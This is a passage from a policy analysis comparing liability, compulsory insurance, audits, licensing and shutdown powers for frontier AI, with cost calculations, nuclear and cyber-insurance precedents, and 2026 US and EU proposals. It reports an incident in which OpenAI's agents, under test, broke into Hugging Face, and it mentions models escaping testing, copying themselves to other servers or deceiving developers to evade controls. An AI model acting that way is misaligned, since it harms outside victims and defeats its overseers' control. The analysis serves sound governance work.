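| Product liability, American or European | Probably nobody owes anything | OpenAI was testing the models, not supplying them to the victim |
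| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Nobody, unless the harm passes a threshold | The size of the harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | OpenAI pays damages and may face prosecution | Congress can't make past conduct a crime |
| Weil's proposal | OpenAI pays Hugging Face compensation and punitive damages | An estimate of how much worse it could have been |

Negligence looks like Hugging Face's best claim under existing law. A company that tests whether agents can hack can foresee that they might attack something outside the test, even if it can't predict the target. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule would help, because when a model has behaved much as a criminal would, a jury could hear the case without more evidence of carelessness. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is more plausible here than usual, since OpenAI was carrying out the activity itself rather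 than just selling a tool. But this form of strict liability traditionally covers injury and physical damage, so Hugging Face might struggle to recover the cost of an investigation or lost business.

Hugging Face's customers would be in a weaker position. They had no contract with OpenAI that covered their losses, which would be purely economic if the intrusion just interrupted their work. They might blame Hugging Face for poor security, but its terms of service could limit what it owed them.

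Weil's proposal would treat the incident as a clear near miss. If a jury decided that the test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, it would award $100 million in punitive damages. If it put the chance at 1 in 1,000, it would award $1 billion. Either award would give every developer a strong reason to contain its agents better, but also a reason to say nothing if its agents broke into a company that didn't know who had attacked it.

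## Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to insure against harm that they couldn't pay for themselves. The developer in the earlier example had $10 billion and declined to spend $50 million a year to halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss, because it couldn't lose more than it owned. An insurer that had to pay after a disaster would charge the developer for that risk every year, so the developer would face some of the cost before any disaster happened. Supporters of the idea, which scholars call regulation by insurance, also expect insurers to inspect developers, set safety conditions and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones, but critics think insurers will do little of this.

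### How much cover the example needs

Suppose the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay on average. The precaution reduces the yearly chance of the loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so it reduces the premium on a $20 billion policy from $20 million to $10 million a year.

| Required cover | Yearly saving if victims always win and collect | Yearly saving if they do so half the time |
|---|---|---|
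| $500m | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| $2bn | $1m | $500,000 |
| $20bn | $10m | $5m |
| $100bn | $50m | $25m |
| $200bn | $100m | $50m |

The $50 million precaution pays for itself only if the required cover is at least $100 billion, or $200 billion if only half of such harms lead to a paid judgment. The developer could still lose its own $10 billion to claims above the policy limit, but this adds at most $5 million to the saving.

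Insurers offer far less than this. The most they could cover for one company is about $20 billion, as noted earlier. Cristian Trout reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they might sell only a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. He doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though he says it did not fund this research.

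Those prices are much higher than the example assumes. At 10%, a $500 million policy costs $50 million a year, while the expected payout on a 1-in-1,000 risk is only $500,000. The insurer is charging for uncertainty and for smaller, more likely accidents. High prices could strengthen the incentive, because an insurer that halved this premium in return for the precaution would save the developer $25 million. But the insurer would need good evidence that the precaution reduced the risk enough to justify the discount.

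Insurance also depends on liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) pointed out to a Californian policy group. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes to others. If the law doesn't let a shop claim for sales it lost in a blackout, the premiums of companies that could cause a blackout won't reflect those lost sales.

### How insurers can reduce risk

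Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, argued in 2012 that insurers can often regulate better than governments. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of their article, they say that government regulators have no general advantage in obtaining the information that regulation requires. Regulators' pay also doesn't depend on results, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

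*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical examples of insurers reducing risk. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers later funded crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. In both cases, insurers could learn from many similar accidents.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance itself reduces harm. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds, a form of insurance, to cover environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, many of them small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. Those companies had been profitable partly because they could go bankrupt instead of cleaning up.

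Insurers could also set conditions for software. A program that reads breast scans scores each one and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but flags more healthy patients. A missed cancer can lead to a payment of about $1 million if the patient sues, while a false alarm costs about $1,200. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) calculates that using the most accurate threshold can make average losses in the worst cases about four times as large as they would be at the threshold that minimises them. An insurer could require the safer threshold in the contract and check that the hospital's supplier used it. This works because the threshold is a single number and the insurer knows roughly what each kind of mistake costs, but nobody has found a comparable setting that makes a frontier model safe.

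### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if the customer had poor incentives to begin with and the insurer's efforts to correct them outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers can limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms.

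Trout thinks AI developers' incentives are poor for several reasons. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit. An accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's. Developers are also racing for market share, and young companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. He expects insurance to add little to the largest developers' ability to pay damages, because they already have far more assets than an insurer would cover.

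He also expects insurers to add little when the victims are the developer's own customers, who can demand a safer product or go elsewhere. He thinks insurers could add the most for disasters that harm strangers, such as a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar but less serious when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

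Trout compares two possible laws. One would require many developers and deployers to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. He thinks insurers would compete for this business on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims before judging how large the risk was. He prefers the other, which would require only the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. It would not let insurers exclude weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure. It would also stop developers from using a "captive", an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm, because a captive is not independent of its owner.

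Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell this much cover, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers could lend it engineers, and each would have reason to watch the others because all of them would share the losses. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint pool. Without a mutual or a pool, the requirement could amount to a ban on frontier AI, which Trout doesn't want.

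An insurer that sold a $2 billion policy would still have little reason to demand the precaution in the example, because it would save the insurer only $1 million a year in expected claims. To justify a cost of $50 million, the precaution would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim by 2.5 percentage points, such as from 4% to 1.5%. Trout's plan therefore works best for precautions that also prevent smaller accidents, such as stronger barriers around agents in testing. It works less well for fallback systems that would only keep a $20 billion loss from becoming a $1 trillion one, because the insurer pays $2 billion either way.

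### The record of cyber insurance

The main opposing case comes from *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for insurance against cyberattacks. It hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the market grew but did little to improve security.

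Most cyber insurers assess customers with long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. They then base the premium mainly on revenue and industry, so spending more on security may not lower it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers often don't know which security measures work. After an attack, the lawyers they provide may discourage investigators from recording what went wrong because victims could use the record in court, so insurance can reduce the company's liability without reducing the danger.

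Schwarcz had earlier made a broader objection with Kenneth Abraham, another insurance law scholar. They argued that most of what insurers do to make customers careful only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages, which falls far short of replacing regulation. They also pointed out that competition weakens an insurer's incentive to invest in safety. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a lower price.

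Trout accepts much of this, and it is one reason he wants a single specialised insurer. He replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and widely require multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone is not enough to log in. He also argues that crude premiums have some value. Charging more to developers that operate on a larger scale gives them a reason to expand more slowly, even if the premium does not depend on how careful they are.

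That would help against reckless growth, but it wouldn't make the developer in the example take the precaution. Under negligence law, a monopoly insurer could also have an incentive to keep the industry's established precautions weak, since that could reduce claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for the catastrophes his mandate covers.

### Nuclear power

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Before it, companies had been unwilling to build American nuclear power stations without affordable cover. Money for accident victims now comes from two layers:

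| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The power station's insurer | $500m |
| Second | The owners of all 95 large reactors, up to $158m for each reactor | $15.0bn |

The total is $15.5 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025), or about $16.3 billion if the government adds a 5% surcharge. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The operator owes nothing above the limit, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

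No accident has used up the first layer of insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, the worst at an American nuclear power station, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

Trout argues that this insurance has made reactors safer. An insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the power stations and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings tend to match the government regulator's. A 1981 study of the premiums found that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%.

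It is hard to know how much of that improvement is due to insurance, because insurers have never had to regulate the industry alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at each power station. The nuclear industry's mutual is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it mainly covers owners' own losses, such as damaged equipment, while the pool covers harm to the public.

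Critics see the cap on liability as a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) described liability limits as crucial to the industry's creation. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in 2021 that the cost to the public had been negligible. But past payments don't measure the value of protection against a disaster that hasn't happened. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that cost $100 billion more than the cap, the industry would be getting free protection worth $100 million a year. Losses on that scale are possible. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima accident would reach ¥7.9 trillion, nearly $70 billion.

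The American arrangement would also be hard to copy for AI because AI has so few leading developers. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to promise about $3 billion. The nuclear insurers' pool has also grown little. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* gives the pool's largest policy as $500 million per site, which Trout says is not much more than in 1957 after inflation.

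### What insurers have done about AI

Many older policies don't mention AI, which can help policyholders because American courts tend to interpret unclear wording in their favour. In 2025 more insurers began to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI in several kinds of professional and management policy. Trout adds that most policies already exclude war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many AI catastrophes anyway.

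Other companies do offer cover for AI. Munich Re began selling insurance for AI performance in 2018, and start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo now compete to insure businesses against mistakes by the AI systems they use or sell. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025) predicts that cover for AI agents and cyberattacks will grow and that car insurance may shrink. AI policies could help a shop whose agent gives customers the wrong price, but they offer much less to the companies that build frontier models. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. In January 2026 Trout wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced.

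Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that insurers' reluctance to cover AI could improve safety, as it did when nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication normal. That may work on a deployer whose customers require it to have insurance, but a developer that can legally operate without insurance can ignore an insurer's refusal. A compulsory scheme would remove that option, but it would also let insurers decide who may build frontier AI.

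### Whether anyone can insure losses that happen together

Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses happening at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, so the expected total is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer with $250 million available can pay all the claims practically every year. But if the companies use the same model and a fault in it causes every loss, the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

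If investors want an extra return of 5% a year for putting up the $10 billion needed to cover correlated losses, the insurer has to collect another $500 million annually, which makes the policies cost six times the expected loss. Independent losses require only $250 million, so the same return adds $12.5 million. Cover against correlated failure would therefore be expensive even if everyone knew the exact probability.

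Insurance for everyday harm could have the same problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) proposes insurance for AI legal advice, so that users share the cost when a mistake ruins one of them. This would work well if mistakes affected users separately, but if an update gave thousands of them the same wrong deadline, the insurer would face all their claims at once.

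Some losses are too large for private insurance at any price. According to Trout, American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital. A $1 trillion loss would use up almost all of it, leaving little to cover people's homes and cars. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could raise money from other investors. Alphabet has used them for earthquakes. But investors can use long records of earthquakes to judge the risk, and no similar record exists for AI catastrophes.

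### What a state backstop would do to incentives

Governments sometimes promise to pay losses that private insurers can't. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. The price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to paying most losses above certain amounts. The government charges no premium in advance, though it can recover some of its payments later through a charge on policyholders. Cyber insurers have asked for similar help, but it is unclear which attacks the government would count as catastrophic.

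Free protection does limited harm in the case of terrorism, because the owner of an office building can do little to prevent an attack. An AI developer has much more control over its own system. If the government paid every loss above $20 billion without charging for the coverage, the developer in the example would save only $10 million in premiums by taking the $50 million precaution, so it would still not take it.

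The result changes if the government charges the developer for covering the remaining $980 billion. A fair fee would be $980 million a year without the precaution and $490 million with it. Including the savings on the private policy, the precaution would save the developer $500 million a year, which equals the precaution's full benefit to society. The government could borrow after a disaster, so it wouldn't need to keep $980 billion in reserve. Trout compares such a fee to a tax on pollution.

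But the government would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe with as little evidence as anyone else. If the government and the private insurer both thought the chance was ten times smaller, the developer would save $50 million and only just break even. Politicians would also face pressure to keep the fee low. The US government's flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for decades and owed the Treasury more than $20 billion in 2025.

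Some moral hazard can remain even without a government backstop. If hospitals and banks depended on a developer's model, a government might rescue the developer after a disaster to keep those institutions running. A developer that expected this would benefit from a state guarantee without paying for it.

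## Testing, audits, licensing and the power to block a system

Liability gives a developer little incentive to prevent a disaster if it expects to go bankrupt or be rescued by the government before paying for the damage. Rules that apply before deployment can still influence such a developer, because a regulator can act before anyone is harmed, by fining it for skipping a test or forbidding it to release the system. But the regulator has to know beforehand what to require, while a court can wait to see what went wrong. American law on frontier models still relies mainly on publication and reporting, although several proposals from 2026 would let officials halt a model.

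### When rules work better than liability

Shavell, the economist who analysed judgment-proof firms, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Regulation works better when firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause, and when they would often escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread, appears late or is hard to trace. Liability works better when firms know more than officials about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, as they usually do. It also costs little to administer until someone is harmed, whereas regulators have to inspect careful firms as well as careless ones.

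Both conditions that favour regulation hold for most of the catastrophes considered here. The developer with $10 billion declined to spend $50 million a year on a precaution because it would save at most $5 million in expected liability. Suppose a statute requires the precaution and sets a fine of $1 million a day. The developer can afford the $365 million fine for a year's breach. It will comply if the regulator has more than about a 14% chance of catching it each year, even though it could not pay for the full harm of a catastrophe.

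Knowledge is more evenly divided between companies and regulators than Shavell's general rule suggests. A developer knows far more than any official about how it trained its model. But a bank doesn't know how many other banks rent the same credit model, and neither bookseller in the Amazon price spiral knew the other's pricing rule. A regulator that can demand records from everyone may be the only one able to see such connections. European financial authorities, for example, used contract registers to find critical suppliers. So for correlated failure and chain reactions, Shavell's condition about knowledge can favour regulation too.

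The cost of administration depends on how many systems the regulator examines. Examining five frontier developers at $20 million each would cost $100 million a year. Examining 100,000 ordinary programs at $50,000 each would cost $5 billion, most of it spent on software that could never cause a catastrophe. Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. Regulation sets a minimum, and liability gives firms a reason to take precautions that the regulator doesn't know about.

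### Proposals for approval

*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposes an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Tutt expects courts to struggle with algorithms because the harms are hard to predict, explain and trace to anyone. His agency would classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm. It could require disclosure, restrict how people use an algorithm, and keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective.

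Tests can't easily rule out rare disasters. If a program makes no errors in 3,000 independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without an error. Even then, testing one copy doesn't show what happens when 1,000 hospitals depend on the program at once.

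In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a voluntary scheme in which an agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The companies behind an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and a victim could collect full damages from any one of them.

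This scheme depends on companies fearing liability, so it is weak against judgment-proof firms. In the running example, the developer expects to pay at most $10 million a year under strict liability, so a certificate is worth at most $10 million a year to the developer. If the agency required the $50 million precaution in exchange for a certificate, the developer would sell its system without one.

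Arbel and colleagues want oversight to begin before there is a finished system to certify, partly because models often have abilities nobody trained them to have. ChatGPT's developers built it to work with language, and people later discovered it could play chess well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the break-in.

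A regulator has to grant or refuse a licence to train a model before the model exists, so it can examine only the developer's security, testing plans and record. A licence to release the model can rely on test results, and a licence to use it can take account of the setting, such as whether a hospital has a backup. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer shows, among other things, that it is accurate and not discriminatory.

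Any licensing system will also block some safe products. Suppose 1 in 1,000 systems is dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 80% of dangerous systems but fail 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems, the tests would on average stop 0.8 dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones. If each mistaken refusal costs $20 million, the mistakes cost $1 billion, so the scheme is worthwhile only if a dangerous system would do more than $1.25 billion of harm on average. Licensing is therefore much easier to justify for programs that control power stations than for all software.

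### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma, between acting with too little knowledge and acting when change has become difficult, applies to all of these proposals. The European Union has had both problems with its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models during the negotiations. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring are late because the technical standards weren't ready, so legislators postponed the main duties for stand-alone systems to December 2027. A system already on sale by then will escape most of these duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. Banks therefore have time to build their operations around software that never had to meet the new requirements.

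In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge advised people facing this dilemma to prefer decisions they could later correct cheaply. The same advice applies to legislation. The main duties in the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but it ends the protection if they can't agree on a replacement.

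The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the draft, would let a federal official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would apparently have to pass another law to cover them.

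### From disclosure to the power to block

The main tools differ in how much they require of the regulator and how directly they control the developer. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What the regulator must know beforehand | Who judges the system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which information matters | Customers, investors and the public | California's SB 53 |
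| Incident reporting | Which events are warnings | The regulator, after the event | New York's RAISE Act |
| Audit | What a good audit covers | An outside examiner | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Duty of care | Little, since a court applies a general standard | A court | Senate talks, September 2026 |
| Licensing | How to test a system, and how safe it should be | The regulator or a licensed examiner | FDA approval of drugs |
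| Power to block | That a particular system is dangerous | The regulator or a judge | EU AI Act |

California's SB 53 mainly requires public reporting (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. Each developer chooses the level of risk at which it will act, so it can comply by publishing an undemanding plan. A developer that commits to more exposes itself to more legal risk, because the state's Attorney General can seek penalties if it fails to follow its plan.

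Under California's *SB 53*, developers send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. These assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. This protects sensitive details, but it means outside experts can't check the assessments.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York will require reports within 72 hours.

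The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so this rule would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in some circumstances. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists loss of control without requiring an injury, so more near misses would be reported.

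### What auditors check

Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). California has so far concentrated on the auditors. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recent laws: SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor's November recommendations would also require developers to undergo independent testing.

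An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan, or whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit, but only the very largest developers would need a continuing assessment of whether their precautions are adequate. The Act's standard for adequacy is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is weak. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The model passes easily, even if its developer has refused to spend $50 million on a precaution that would reduce the expected loss by $500 million. A better standard would compare the cost of each further precaution with the harm it prevents. The bill's standard also requires the auditor to estimate the probability of a catastrophe,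 for which there is hardly any evidence, as the break-even calculations showed.

### Duties of care and emergency orders in America

A duty of care requires reasonable precautions and leaves a court to decide what was reasonable, so the law doesn't need to give detailed instructions. If a regulator can enforce the duty before any harm occurs, it does more than ordinary negligence law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 came close to this by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The later rewrite removed that prohibition. Stan's report on the Senate talks of September 2026 describes an attempt to combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models.

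California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also moved towards stronger regulatory tools. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's November 2026 recommendations include an emergency shutdown power.

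The federal government has no comparable power over releases and relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and a developer that refuses to take part breaks no law, even though such a developer is the most likely to need checking.

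### Europe's rules for models and uses

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them and inform the companies that build on them. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and to request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No American frontier law gives officials an equivalent power.

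The rules for high-risk uses cover much simpler systems. They apply to AI that assesses creditworthiness, welfare claims or job applicants, sorts emergency patients by urgency, or serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, test its accuracy, keep records and report serious incidents. In most of these uses the developer certifies its own compliance. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market.

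Self-certification keeps costs down, but it lets the company that wants to sell the system judge whether it complies. The European rules for these uses are therefore closer to compulsory paperwork and testing, with a power to intervene later, than to Tutt's approval agency.

### The proposals of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal. It would require all frontier developers to publish reports on new models and report critical incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's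 development, release or internal use.

Trahan has said that private bodies would do the checking because the federal government can't verify every model itself and shouldn't try, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group also opposes the bill's limits on state law. Its president had complained that the June draft turned a floor for regulation into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

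That dispute has changed the bill's prospects. Lau and colleagues report that, as of 1 December, Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes another group of representatives' outline for a SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers and would also let states set stricter rules.

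Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators and reports on major incidents. Baker Botts notes that it would also override some state laws on the same subjects. Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out broader principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls for compulsory risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Under his proposal, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that he wants federal law to allow stricter state rules in many areas and preserve existing civil liability.

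Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei argues in his essay that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

The powers to block a system differ in who decides and what they must show:

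| Law or proposal | Who decides | What triggers the power | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Need to enforce the Act or contain a systemic risk | Review by the EU's courts |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; hearing and court review |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk from one of three listed causes | The judge decides before the order takes effect |
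| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Court review after the order takes effect |

California's proposal sets the most explicit limits on officials. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide first, which protects better against a mistaken order but takes more time.

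The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but President Trump can veto their bills. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republican votes would be enough. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats would therefore need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan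 legislation but describes its timing and scope as uncertain.

### Three failures that the rules should cover

Three invented cases show how much of the danger from wide use these rules cover. In the first, a correlated failure, an update to a triage program makes 1,000 hospitals send seriously ill patients home on the same day, and 60 die. In the second, a chain reaction, car-charging agents from several companies respond to one another's bids for cheap electricity until they overload a city's supply. In the third, a cumulative harm, a benefits agency gradually loses the staff who could overrule its software.

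| Regime | Triage update | Charging agents | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws, FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft | No | No | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Possibly, if the program uses one | Possibly, if the agents use one | Possibly, if the software uses one |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Yes | Probably not | Partly |
| Tutt's agency | Yes, if it also reviews updates | Only if it tests agents together | Partly, through limits on use |

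The American laws and bills in the table fail for the same reasons as in the earlier blackout and debt cases. Triage and benefits programs usually fall below the computing threshold. Even if the systems run on frontier models, none of the three harms has a cause listed in the laws or bills. A developer's general tests might happen to find the fault, but the Secretary of Commerce couldn't issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

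The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The bill may therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. California's recommendations are harder to assess because the state hasn't yet written the proposed standards, but most of the recommendations concern developers of advanced models.

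The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems handle the triage program better, once they apply, because they require its developer to test it and monitor how it performs in use. But the Act treats each system separately, so the developer doesn't have to work out what would happen if every hospital lost the program at once. Approval can also become outdated when software changes. The FDA handles this for some medical software by approving a plan for future updates along with the original product.

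The charging agents are harder to cover, because a program that looks for cheap electricity probably isn't a safety component of the grid. If all the agents used one general-purpose model, its developer would have to consider risks that spread through the products built on it, but couldn't see the instructions each car company had given its agent. Britain's rule that chargers must wait a random time before responding would be more useful than any test of a single agent.

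The Act would require the benefits agency to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but not to keep enough staff to process claims if the system failed. A program like Robodebt's might not count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The most harmful part of Robodebt was simple arithmetic, so a law whose scope depends on technical sophistication would be unlikely to cover it.

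Supporters of frontier laws can fairly reply that legislators wrote them to address weapons and uncontrollable models, and that other agencies supervise hospitals, electricity and banks. Existing financial rules cover shared suppliers and chain reactions in trading better than any AI statute. The gaps are largest where no single regulator is responsible, as in logistics, or where the government runs the system.

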